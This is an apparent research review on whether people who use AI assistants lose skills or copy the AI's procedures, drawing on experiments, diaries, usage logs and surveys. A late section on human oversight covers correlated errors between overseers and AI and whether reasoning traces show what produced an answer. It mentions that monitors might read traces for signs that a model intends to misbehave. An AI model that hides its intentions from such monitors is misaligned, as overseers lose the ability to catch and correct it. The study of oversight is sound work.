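It is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the student population that would lower supervised scores and raise unsupervised ones. Still, the estimate for learning is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2 per cent to a 44 per cent fall in the odds. The researchers could not see who used AI, and different groups of students did the homework and took the placement tests. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

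Rismanchian and colleagues interpret the pattern as population-wide cognitive surrender. Their data fit that interpretation but show only how long students took and whether they answered correctly. A student who pasted a problem into an AI tool and copied the answer would look the same in these records as one who asked for an explanation, read it quickly and later forgot it.

### What students did, and in what order

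*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is the classroom-style study that comes closest to measuring procedure. In it, 117 university students spent two hours reading and writing an essay about the future of education, then another hour revising it. The researchers randomly assigned them to revise with ChatGPT, with a human writing expert, with a set of automated checking tools, or without extra help.

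The software recorded clicks, mouse movements and typing throughout. The researchers sorted these records into seven activities: reading the task instructions, planning, monitoring progress, evaluating the essay, reading the source material, writing, and consulting whatever help was available. They then estimated how likely each activity was to follow each other one:

P(b after a) = times b came next after a / times anything came next after a

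A map of these probabilities shows the usual order of a group's work. Students without extra help tended to move between writing, the source material and the instructions. Those with ChatGPT repeatedly cycled through consulting it, writing and evaluating. Some of this difference is inevitable, because only students with a chat window can keep returning to it. The comparison with students who had a human expert is more informative, since they had a chat window too. They moved more often than the ChatGPT group between writing and reading, and between the instructions and evaluation, and did not fall into the same loop.

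The ChatGPT group improved its essays by about two points more than each of the other groups. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the topic, how well they did on a test about a related topic, or how motivated they said they were.

Fan and colleagues warn of "metacognitive laziness", in which students leave the AI to plan, monitor and evaluate their work. Their data support this only in part. Students with ChatGPT planned and monitored about as often as students without help, and went back to the instructions more often. They were also more likely to go from planning to reading, which looks like a sensible way to find something specific. The researchers acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness.

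The study found that an AI can change the order in which people work while they are using it. The researchers stopped recording when the revision ended, so they could not tell whether the new order lasts. A third stage, in which students wrote a new essay without help, would have shown whether those who had used ChatGPT still worked in a different order from the others. Even a lasting change might have been a habit they developed around the tool, because they had used ChatGPT as an adviser and had not watched it research and write an essay.

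In a better-known study, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and according to Oertel and colleagues they remained less engaged when they later wrote without it. Only 18 people took part in that last session. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, treat the study as suggestive at most and note that a published comment has documented problems with its analysis and reporting. In any case, researchers could infer little from brain connectivity about the steps a writer follows.

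### Calculators and other helpful tools

People have also worried about earlier aids to thinking, of which calculators are the best studied. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which both found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

Chatbots might differ from calculators because they can take over the whole problem, whereas a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis with early and limited support. It fits the finding that people who asked for complete answers to fraction problems did worse alone than people who asked for hints. But someone could use a chatbot much like a calculator, handing over only the part they don't need to learn.

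Some chatbot studies have also found later gains. Fan and colleagues cite work by Alneyadi and Wardat in which students who learned about electromagnetism with ChatGPT scored higher on a later test than students with human tutors. They also cite a review of 24 randomized studies in which chatbots improved learning, as well as other studies that found no benefit or a decline in mathematics performance. Some of the positive studies did not randomly assign students, and a test at the end of a course may cover exactly what the chatbot taught. Still, together with the calculator studies, the positive results make it hard to argue that outside help always weakens people's own abilities.

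Shen and Tamkin also mention research by Wu and others on writing tasks such as welcome emails and performance reviews. People wrote better with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they worked alone. They returned to their old standard rather than getting worse, so they had probably kept their old method too.

### Why people do worse alone

There is some direct evidence for lost motivation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* counts skipped problems as wrong, so part of the gap in its results comes from people giving up. It is possible to set those problems aside:

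accuracy on attempted problems = share solved / (1 − share skipped)

In the second fraction experiment, people who had used AI solved 79 per cent of the problems they attempted (0.71 / 0.90), while the others solved 83 per cent (0.77 / 0.93). The AI group may also have put less effort into the problems they attempted, so the calculation does not rule out motivation as the whole explanation.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have just had answers within seconds come to expect quick results, which makes working alone feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they are capable of. Their experiments tested neither idea. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) argues that handing planning and evaluation to AI may reduce people's interest in a task because they are less involved in it. But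 Fan and colleagues found no difference in motivation after an hour with ChatGPT.

The logic puzzle results point more towards lost practice. In the final stage, heavy users averaged 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78 for their matches, and still placed fewer objects correctly. People who had stopped trying would probably have answered faster. The heavy users cannot have copied a poor method from the AI, because it revealed only positions, without any reasoning. The remaining possibilities are that they had learned less because they worked through fewer puzzles themselves, or that they differed from their matches in some way the researchers did not measure.

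Lost practice is also a natural explanation for the programmers' results, since the largest gap was in debugging and the AI group had run into fewer errors. But Shen and Tamkin did not record how hard people tried on the quiz.

None of these studies provides good evidence that people copied a poor procedure. The fraction experiments are slight evidence against people adopting the assistant's procedures. A correct worked solution is a good procedure, so people who adopted it should have done better afterwards. If the assistant showed its working, most people do not seem to have benefited from it. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent of the final problems, about the same as people who had never had help.

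People may still sometimes adopt an AI's procedure. The participants had little reason to study the assistant's method, and none of the researchers recorded the steps people took on the unaided test. In the results, someone who did worse after copying a poor method would look the same as someone who was out of practice. Kumar and colleagues' experiment on creative ideas left a similar doubt.

A future experiment could separate the three explanations by changing what happens just before the unaided test. Suppose Henrik has used a research assistant for a year and now judges health claims less accurately than before. If he has lost motivation, paying him for correct answers should help. If he has adopted the assistant's procedure and it suits him badly, a reminder to start with a guess and look for someone who disagrees should restore much of his accuracy. If he is out of practice, he will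 need to work through a few claims with feedback before he improves. Researchers could randomly assign people like Henrik to the payment, the reminder or the practice, and record their searches to see whether the reminder changed the order of their steps.

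## How people search with AI: diaries, usage logs and surveys

In most laboratory experiments on AI, researchers choose the tasks and people finish them within about an hour. Diaries, usage logs and surveys can follow people for longer and on work closer to what they normally do, so habits have more time to form. But studies that use these methods rarely include a later task without AI, which a direct test of procedural adoption would need.

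### The steps people drop when they ask ChatGPT

Information scientists have names for the steps of a search. Ellis, Cox and Hall published a model in 1993 with eight behaviours, which Henrik's question about magnesium can illustrate. *Starting* is his first query. *Chaining* is following a lead, such as a link from a news story to the trial it describes. *Browsing* is reading about sleep without looking for anything in particular. *Differentiating* is choosing between sources, such as preferring a hospital's page to one from a shop that sells the tablets. *Monitoring* is going back regularly to a source he trusts. *Extracting* is picking out what he needs, such as the dose. *Verifying* is checking it, perhaps with the cousin who is a pharmacist, and *ending* is finishing the search.

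*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) used this model to compare people who searched with ChatGPT and people who used Google. The researchers randomly assigned 80 people to one of the tools and asked them to learn about nutrition and meal planning over eight weekdays. The Google group added "-ai" to every query to hide Google's AI summaries. Each morning the researchers suggested a subtopic, such as how to eat healthily while travelling. Participants spent at least 10 minutes learning about it with their assigned tool, then at least 20 writing a diary entry about how they had gone about it.

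The researchers coded the entries from the second day onwards, 98 from ChatGPT users and 140 from Google users.

| What people described doing | ChatGPT entries | Google entries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Following up with their own queries or links | 37% | 28% |
| Browsing | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing information by personal relevance | 44% | 49% |
| Choosing information by credibility | 0% | 31% |
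| Going back regularly to a particular source | 0% | 19% |
| Taking away general principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away a product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |
| Checking another source | 3% | 19% |

One ChatGPT user began by giving a rough height, weight and activity level and asking how much of each macronutrient to eat. A Google user with much the same question searched for the amounts recommended for a balanced meal. ChatGPT could give a narrow answer even to a broad question, because it had kept personal details from earlier days. It also tended to offer meal plans and shopping lists to people who had asked about principles.

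Some of these differences come from the tools themselves. Google users see a list of websites and have to choose one, while ChatGPT users get a single answer and have few sources to compare. Fan and colleagues' essay experiment had the same problem, since only students with a chat window could keep returning to it.

The difference in checking is harder to explain this way, since anyone with a browser can open a second website. Google users described doing so in 27 entries, compared with three for ChatGPT users, two of them by the same person. In another three entries, ChatGPT users said they meant to check something but didn't describe doing it.

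The percentages are less precise than they look. The 98 ChatGPT entries came from 14 people, an average of seven each, so one person's habits could affect several entries. Participants may also have left things out of their diaries. Mittal and colleagues describe the counts as a guide to where the groups differed, not as quantitative measurements.

Many participants also did not finish, leaving 14 of 40 in the ChatGPT group and 21 of 40 in the Google group. Some quit because the diaries or screenshots were too much work, and the researchers removed others who kept submitting poor entries. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay so if different kinds of people drop out of each. Among those who finished, for example, 43 per cent of the ChatGPT group were women, compared with 19 per cent of the Google group.

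On a final test of what they had learned, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group 12.86 (p = 0.069). That p-value seems to come from a one-sided test, which only detects a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. This is weak evidence that people learned less with ChatGPT.

The clearest gap was on a question about reading a nutrition label, which 57 per cent of the ChatGPT group and 95 per cent of the Google group got right. The groups had done about equally well on it before the experiment. Some ChatGPT users had complained in their diaries that they saw no real labels, which would explain the result. The ChatGPT group also did worse on a question comparing animal and plant protein, which 21 per cent got right, against 57 per cent of the Google group. One ChatGPT user had written that it "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat". But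 the researchers tested each of the nine multiple-choice questions separately, so a difference or two could easily have arisen by chance.

The diaries are more relevant to procedural adoption than the test scores are. ChatGPT users asked a question, followed it up and took what they needed from the answer. They left the steps in between to ChatGPT, which is cognitive offloading. They did not begin to make a plan, search widely and then summarize, as an AI research assistant does. One participant intended to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans after the study, which would also be offloading.

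The experiment can't show whether people would keep skipping these steps after they stopped using ChatGPT. To test that, the researchers would have had to give everyone Google on a ninth day. If the former ChatGPT users had still browsed less and paid less attention to credibility, that would have been carry-over. It might not have been adoption, though, because people can lose the habit of checking sources without learning a new procedure.

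### Researchers who keep using an AI research tool

Asta is a set of AI research tools from the Allen Institute for AI. One of them, PaperFinder, returns a ranked list of papers with a short summary of why each is relevant. Another, ScholarQA, writes a report in sections, and clicking a citation shows excerpts from the cited paper that support the claim. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) releases and analyses the Asta Interaction Dataset, which contains 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and similar actions from February to August 2025. A language model sorted a sample of 30,000 queries by what the user wanted.

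People's queries became more specific with experience. Broad exploration of a topic fell from 61 per cent of people's first queries to 56 per cent of their second to tenth and 53 per cent of later ones. Over the same stages, requests for evidence or citations rose from 6 to 10 per cent, and queries that specified a research method rose from 42 to 47 per cent.

Haddad and colleagues interpret this as learning, but there are other possible explanations. A researcher who starts a project with broad questions will probably have narrower ones a month later, whatever tool they use. People who keep using the tool may also differ from those who stop. Fewer than 10 per cent of users sent ten or more queries, so if the first stage includes people who never came back, their departure could account for some of the change. However, the researchers say they tracked the same users through the stages.

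Users' clicking also changed between their first and fourth queries. The rate of clicking on the evidence behind a claim in ScholarQA rose by 27 per cent, while the rate of clicking through to papers from PaperFinder fell by 24 per cent. Haddad and colleagues think PaperFinder's users found enough information in the list itself.

The ScholarQA result is some evidence against the idea that people inevitably check less as they get used to AI. Opening a card takes one click, whereas Mittal and colleagues' ChatGPT users had to find another source themselves. But reading an excerpt the tool has chosen is a fairly weak check. It could reveal that ScholarQA had misread a passage, but not that it had missed a better paper. People opened at least one paper from only about 4 to 6 per cent of ScholarQA reports, depending on the report's quality.

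The logs also contain a little evidence on whether people follow an order an AI sets out. ScholarQA's sections start closed, showing only a one-sentence summary, so the logs record which ones people open and when. Users skipped the introduction 43 per cent of the time, and in 52 per cent of reports they opened sections out of order. A report's order is different from the order of the steps that produced it, but people who ignore the report's order may not take in much of the order of the steps either.

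Users also kept their old habit of searching by keyword. Short strings such as "piracetam efficacy" remained the most common kind of query, even though both tools can handle full questions, and experienced users still typed them. Some users pasted in whole paragraphs from their drafts or asked for research ideas. The average query was 17 words long in PaperFinder and 37 in ScholarQA.

### Longer queries on an ordinary search engine

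Haddad and colleagues also looked at Semantic Scholar, a conventional academic search engine. Between 2022 and 2025, the average query there grew from 4.8 words to more than 6. The share of queries that set a condition, such as a date range, rose from 7 to 10 per cent. The share that mentioned a relationship between two things, such as one causing the other, rose from 65 to 78 per cent.

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Haddad and colleagues suggest that people now expect more of search engines because they have used AI tools. If so, habits from using AI would be carrying over, on a large scale, to a site where people are not talking to an AI. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and several others are plausible.

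Queries may have grown longer because Semantic Scholar had different users in 2025, including more students or more people from fields with long technical terms. Some people may have pasted in search terms from a chatbot, which would make queries longer without showing a lasting effect of AI use. The search engine may also have become better at handling long queries, which would encourage people to write them. Even the size of the increase is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the average Semantic Scholar query as 5.35 words. About 98 per cent of the site's queries were still strings of keywords, so people were not writing to it as they would to a chatbot.

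Following individuals would rule out some of these explanations. Suppose that some Semantic Scholar users took up AI tools in a given year and others did not. Then one could estimate

carry-over = (change in query length among people who took up AI) − (change among people who did not)

An improvement to the search engine would affect both groups and cancel out. The estimate could still be wrong if the people who began using AI were already changing how they searched, for instance because they had just started a doctorate.

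Even a convincing finding that people write longer queries after using chatbots would not show procedural adoption, because they would be keeping their own way of addressing a chatbot rather than taking over its way of doing research. A change in the sequence of queries would be better evidence. An AI research assistant typically breaks a question into parts and searches for each in turn. If people who had watched one began to do the same on Semantic Scholar, their sessions should contain more runs of queries in which each query covers a different part of one topic. Haddad and colleagues did not report on such runs.

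### Old habits in a new tool

Haddad and colleagues suggest that people keep typing keywords into tools that understand whole sentences partly because of *functional fixedness*, the tendency to use a thing only in familiar ways. In a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, for example, people have to find a way to mount a candle using a box of tacks. Many fail to see that the box could hold the candle, because they think of it only as a container for the tacks.

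Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, studied functional fixedness in people's use of ChatGPT. They asked 450 people what they expected from it, then had each use it for one of six decisions, on subjects like diet, public safety and the ethics of AI. People's prompts reflected their habits from other tools. Experienced search engine users wrote structured, less conversational prompts and hardly changed them as they went. Frequent users of voice assistants tended to give commands. Frequent ChatGPT users hedged less and adjusted their approach more often.

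The researchers grouped people by the experience they already had, so other differences between these groups could explain some of the results. For example, people who use ChatGPT a lot may be more willing to experiment. But the pattern fits Fischer and colleagues' script theory, according to which people doing an unfamiliar activity borrow parts from activities they know.

The narrow questions in Mittal and colleagues' diaries may also have come from habits of conversation that people had long before they used AI. One ChatGPT user felt it was like having a free nutritional coach, and the researchers think the chat format led people to treat the exchange as a social one. It would be odd to ask a coach for a general overview of macronutrients without mentioning one's own diet.

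These findings are mixed evidence for procedural adoption. They suggest that habits carry over from one tool to another, so habits formed with an AI assistant could plausibly affect how people later use a search engine. But they also suggest that established habits are hard to change, even when a different approach would work better with the new tool. Someone who has typed keywords into search engines for 20 years probably won't stop after watching an assistant work a few times.

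When ChatGPT did not meet their expectations, participants in the experiment wrote more detailed prompts with more varied language. This fits script theory, which holds that people revise a script when it stops getting them what they want. But the script the participants revised was for using ChatGPT. If an AI research assistant usually gives people a satisfactory report, they may have little reason to change how they use it, and even less reason to change how they work without it.

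### What workers say has changed

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in a wide range of jobs who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 examples of how they used it, such as drafting a pamphlet for diabetes patients or finding laws relevant to a case. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had changed the effort that different kinds of thinking took.

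Respondents said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of the examples. They usually reported that thinking took less effort with AI, including in 79 per cent of the examples for understanding and organizing information and 55 per cent for evaluating it.

Lee and colleagues concluded from people's written explanations that AI leads people to spend less effort gathering information and more verifying it. One lawyer found that ChatGPT made up information to support whatever point the lawyer was trying to make, and that checking it by hand took valuable time. The researchers also concluded that people do less of the problem-solving themselves, but have to fit the AI's answer into their own work, and that they move from doing a task to supervising it, which the researchers call "stewardship".

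If these accounts are accurate, people who work with AI develop new procedures that complement the AI's. The AI searches and drafts, while the person sets the goal and checks and edits the result. Someone could become very good at this without ever planning or searching the way the AI does. It is also unclear what form these procedures would take when the person works without AI.

A few answers describe something like carry-over. Thirteen of the 319 people said they thought critically about AI's output to improve their own skills. One of them studied ChatGPT's corrections to an important email and said that later emails needed fewer corrections. Another made sure to understand a piece of code well enough to do it alone next time. These people were trying to learn, which fits the theory that lasting effects depend on mindful engagement. Their answers don't show how often people learn from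 AI without trying, since people may be unable to report learning they haven't noticed.

In Lee and colleagues' survey, 114 people described checking AI output against outside sources or their own expertise, while the ChatGPT users in Mittal and colleagues' diary study rarely mentioned checking. Lee and colleagues counted people who gave at least one such example, whereas Mittal and colleagues counted diary entries, which may explain some of the apparent conflict. Workers may also check more because they could lose their jobs over mistakes. One respondent checked a document for a professional review because errors in it could have led to suspension.

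The wording of the survey probably contributed too. Lee and colleagues first explained critical thinking with examples, including verifying the accuracy of computer code. They then asked those who said they had thought critically for a real example. This is a sensible way to learn what critical thinking with AI looks like, but it is likely to produce more reports of checking than a diary about how people's searches went.

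Lee and colleagues also analysed when people reported thinking critically. The more confident people were that AI could do a task, the less likely they were to report it. The coefficient was −0.69 for each point on a five-point scale of confidence, so each extra point multiplied the odds by

e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.50

It halved the odds. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task raised them by about 30 per cent.

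Confidence in AI may make people careless, but Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation. Confidence can also be justified. Someone who has checked a hundred of ChatGPT's spelling corrections without finding a mistake has good reason to stop checking. Lee and colleagues also found that some people confused spending less effort on a task with spending less effort on thinking critically about it.

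### Surveys of habits of thought

Lee and colleagues asked about particular tasks, but Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked about general habits, which are closer to what procedural adoption would change. For *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, they surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. Students rated their agreement with statements about their trust in generative AI, their use of it and their habits of thought in coursework.

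Heavier users reported less reflection: they were less inclined to monitor their own understanding and notice gaps in it. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with reflection 0.66 standard deviations lower, critical thinking 0.41 lower, and need for understanding 0.21 lower. Need for understanding is the wish to know why something works, not just how to do it. Neither experience with AI nor being further along in a degree significantly changed these relationships. Students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers used AI more, and Choudhuri and colleagues warn that these students may be especially vulnerable.

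The paper's exact figures call for some caution because not all of them are consistent. For example, the estimated indirect association between trust and reflection is −0.39, which is outside the reported 95% confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45.

An earlier, larger survey had a similar result. In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) combined questionnaires and interviews with 666 people and found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of this relationship. Younger people depended more on AI and had lower scores, while people with more education had higher scores regardless of how much they used AI. In *Correction* (2025), Gerlich replaced a table that mistakenly duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected.

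Neither survey covers the steps students follow when they search, so a student who reports little reflection might search in any order. The students also didn't complete a task without AI. If they do most of their coursework with it, their answers may describe how they work with AI rather than how they would work alone.

### Why these surveys cannot show direction

Choudhuri and colleagues suspect a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students hand over their thinking, become worse at it and then need AI more. Their statistical model has arrows running from trust to AI use and from AI use to habits of thought. But the researchers drew those arrows on the basis of theory, and the data cannot confirm which way they should point. A correlation is the same in both directions:

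r(AI use, reflection) = r(reflection, AI use)

So the same numbers could arise because students who dislike reflecting are more attracted to a tool that spares them the effort. A third factor could also explain them. A student with a night job has less time to reflect and more reason to use ChatGPT, even if reflection and ChatGPT use don't affect each other. In Gerlich's survey, age is an obvious candidate, since younger people used AI more and scored lower. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they can report only associations.

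Self-reports may also be inaccurate because people may not know how much they use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people on short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In the first experiment, one group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with an AI model, and chose AI for 33 per cent of the tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47 per cent. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent.

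Because the predictions and the behaviour came from different groups, the comparison does not show that any particular person misjudged their own use. It also concerns expected use, whereas surveys usually ask about past use. Having a chatbot on the screen may also have encouraged people to use it. Still, if people generally underestimate how readily they turn to AI, they may also fail to notice or remember many of the times they do.

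The effect of such errors on a survey depends on who makes them. Let U be a student's true AI use, R their reflection and e the error in their report, so that reported use is U + e. Then, if the survey measures reflection accurately,

cov(U + e, R) = cov(U, R) + cov(e, R)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If everyone understates their use by the same amount, the last term is zero and the error does no harm. If unreflective students are the ones who fail to notice how much they use AI, the survey will make the negative relationship look weaker than it is. If reflective students understate their use more, perhaps because they are embarrassed by it, the survey will make the relationship look stronger, and could even produce one where none exists.

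Fernandes and colleagues' logic experiment suggested that reports of reflection may be no more accurate than reports of AI use. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In Yu and colleagues' second experiment, people expected AI to save about 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8. On the easier tasks, it made people about 10 seconds slower, which the researchers attributed to the effort of using a chat interface. Writing prompts took an average of 49 seconds across all the tasks. This is a reason for caution about Lee and colleagues' finding that AI reduces effort. People who used AI in Yu and colleagues' experiment did report less mental effort than those who worked alone, but the difference was smaller than people had predicted.

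The third experiment comes closer to showing the direction of causation because the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Participants then chose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also more inclined to believe that AI would be faster.

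Using AI can lead people to use it more, at least within a single session. Yu and colleagues measured whether people chose AI but not how they worked without it, so their result is evidence of a growing habit of offloading, not of procedural adoption. It also suggests that causation in the surveys may run both ways. Students who would rather not reflect may turn to AI sooner, and using it once may make them more likely to use it again.

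## How independent a human overseer can be

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI research assistant to write advice for customers, and a pharmacist has to approve each piece. For a piece on magnesium and sleep, the assistant finds and summarizes trials and concludes that the tablets are worth trying, but it never checks which medicines they interfere with, such as certain antibiotics. The pharmacist has always started with the customer's other medicines and would notice the gap at once. But if the pharmacist has come to work like the assistant, and checks the advice by searching for trials on magnesium and sleep, they may miss the interactions too.

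This is the main safety worry about procedural adoption. An overseer helps by catching the system's mistakes, so it matters which cases the overseer gets wrong as well as how many.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Let pA be the chance that the AI gets a case wrong and pH the chance that the human does. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the two tend to fail on the same cases. The chance that both fail is then

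pA × pH + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA) × pH(1 − pH))

If an AI is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and a human is wrong on 20 per cent (both figures are invented), and their errors are independent, both fail on 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent, of cases. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, this rises by 0.5 × 0.12, or 6 percentage points, to 8 per cent, where 0.12 is the product of the two error rates' standard deviations (0.3 × 0.4). The correlation therefore raises the share of the AI's mistakes that the human misses from one in five to four in five.

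Adopting the AI's procedure might also make the human more accurate. Suppose it halves the human's error rate to 10 per cent. With ρ at 0.5, both now fail on

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5 per cent

of cases. This overseer makes half as many mistakes as the independent one but lets through nearly three times as many of the AI's. The improvement in accuracy is worth having only while ρ stays below about 0.11. Above that, more than the original 2 per cent of mistakes get through.

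In the original example, the independent human and the AI disagree on 26 per cent of cases. After the human adopts the AI's procedure, they disagree on only 9 per cent. A manager who judged the arrangement by how rarely the two disagreed could easily see this change as progress.

The comparison somewhat understates the case for adoption, though, because it assumes that the overseer started out fully independent. Some cases are hard for everyone, so people and AI systems probably share some mistakes even before adoption. If ρ was already 0.2, then 4.4 per cent of mistakes got through at the start, and halving the human's error rate would be worthwhile until ρ reached about 0.38. The result depends on how much adoption raises the correlation, which no published study appears to have estimated.

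Researchers could estimate it by extending the experiment in which two groups watch an AI follow different scripts. Later, everyone would work through new cases alone, without seeing the AI's answers, and the AI would do the same cases. The formula rearranges to

ρ = (share of cases both got wrong − pA × pH) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pH(1 − pH))

If people who had watched the script the AI was using had a higher ρ than people who had watched the other script, the difference would be the missing number. The study would need many cases, since an AI that is wrong on 10 per cent of 200 cases makes only 20 mistakes that a person could share.

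### Mistakes that people and AI already share

The closest evidence on shared mistakes comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them.

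These were omission errors like those Skitka's group found in simulated cockpits. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of images with many AI errors, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary screening. The prompts marked places on an image without showing any procedure. The result suggests that an AI can make people's errors more like its own just by directing their attention. Any effect of people adopting the AI's procedure would be additional.

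A second person is not necessarily more independent than the first. In another experiment that the review describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A colleague who has seen the assistant's report and repeats its conclusion could therefore mislead the cousin as much as the assistant would.

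But shared errors do not always make people working with AI less accurate than people working without it. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists look at each set of images. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, with 44 per cent less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure how often the readers and the AI made errors on the same cases. If the AI did make the readers less independent, its accuracy seems to have more than made up for it. This may depend on the task, since a radiologist can check a marked spot in a moment, while a long report takes much longer to check.

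### Whether the displayed steps produced the answer

The independence argument also assumes that someone who copies the steps on the screen will work the way the AI does. That is doubtful, because the steps the AI displays may not be the ones that led to its answer.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They used traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 grade-school arithmetic problems. To find the real influences, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. By their definition, sentence c influences a later sentence if

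M(all earlier sentences) ≠ M(all earlier sentences except c)

where M is the sentence that the model writes next, and ≠ means that the two versions differ in meaning.

Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would have changed without the influential sentence. They averaged 29 per cent correct, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the best scored 48 per cent. Taking longer over a question did not help, and neither did a technical background or frequent use of AI.

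Agreement among readers did not make an answer reliable either. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of people chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40 per cent of the time. People got 37.8 per cent of the DeepSeek questions right but only 20.9 per cent of the Qwen questions. The Qwen score is worse than guessing, so people were evidently drawn to sentences that looked important but weren't.

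In one example, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target sentence gives the length of each sprint, and it depends on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model began a different sentence, about what it should find first. An obvious but wrong guess is that the target sentence depends on an earlier one that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

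The same example makes the result less alarming. The 60 metres are in the problem, so the model could still find the number after the researchers removed a sentence that repeated it. A remark can also affect what a model writes next without affecting the final answer, and Levy and colleagues did not test for that. A reader can check the arithmetic without knowing which sentence led to which. The experiment is good evidence that people misread a trace when they treat it as a record of causes, but weaker evidence that traces are useless for finding mistakes. It also did not involve the summaries that most users see.

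The way developers train reasoning models helps explain the gap. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the text before the answer can carry part of the model's computation, but training does not directly grade it. Training rewards the final answer, so it favours whatever text helps produce a good one, whether or not a reader would understand how it helps. They see an advantage in this, because the text may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as signs that the model intends to misbehave, and an automated monitor could look for them.

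Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University is more sceptical. The Decoder reports that the group's position paper cites experiments in which some models trained on nonsensical or incorrect intermediate steps did better than models trained on coherent ones. The two positions are partly compatible, because a text can help a model reach an answer in a different way than a reader assumes. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do.

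If the steps an AI displays did not produce its answer, a person who adopts them as a procedure will not necessarily fail where the AI fails. The procedure may be worse than the person's own, perhaps because the summary omitted checks the model made. The person's error rate would then rise, but their errors might be no more correlated with the AI's than before.

This is less reassuring for research assistants, because much of what they display is a record of actions. If the screen shows a search for "magnesium sleep trials", the assistant presumably ran that search. A person who runs the same search will find many of the same pages and miss many of the same ones, regardless of what happened inside the model. People who adopt the assistant's workflow therefore seem more likely to miss the same sources than to make the same errors in judging what both have read.

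### Endoscopists before and after AI

An overseer can also become less useful by losing skill, which would raise pH even if ρ stayed at zero. The best-known evidence from professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used it only on certain days, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the centres introduced the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. These doctors found at least one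 adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors with almost twice as many of these patients may have had to hurry. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing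 the instrument, which is when they do much of the inspection.

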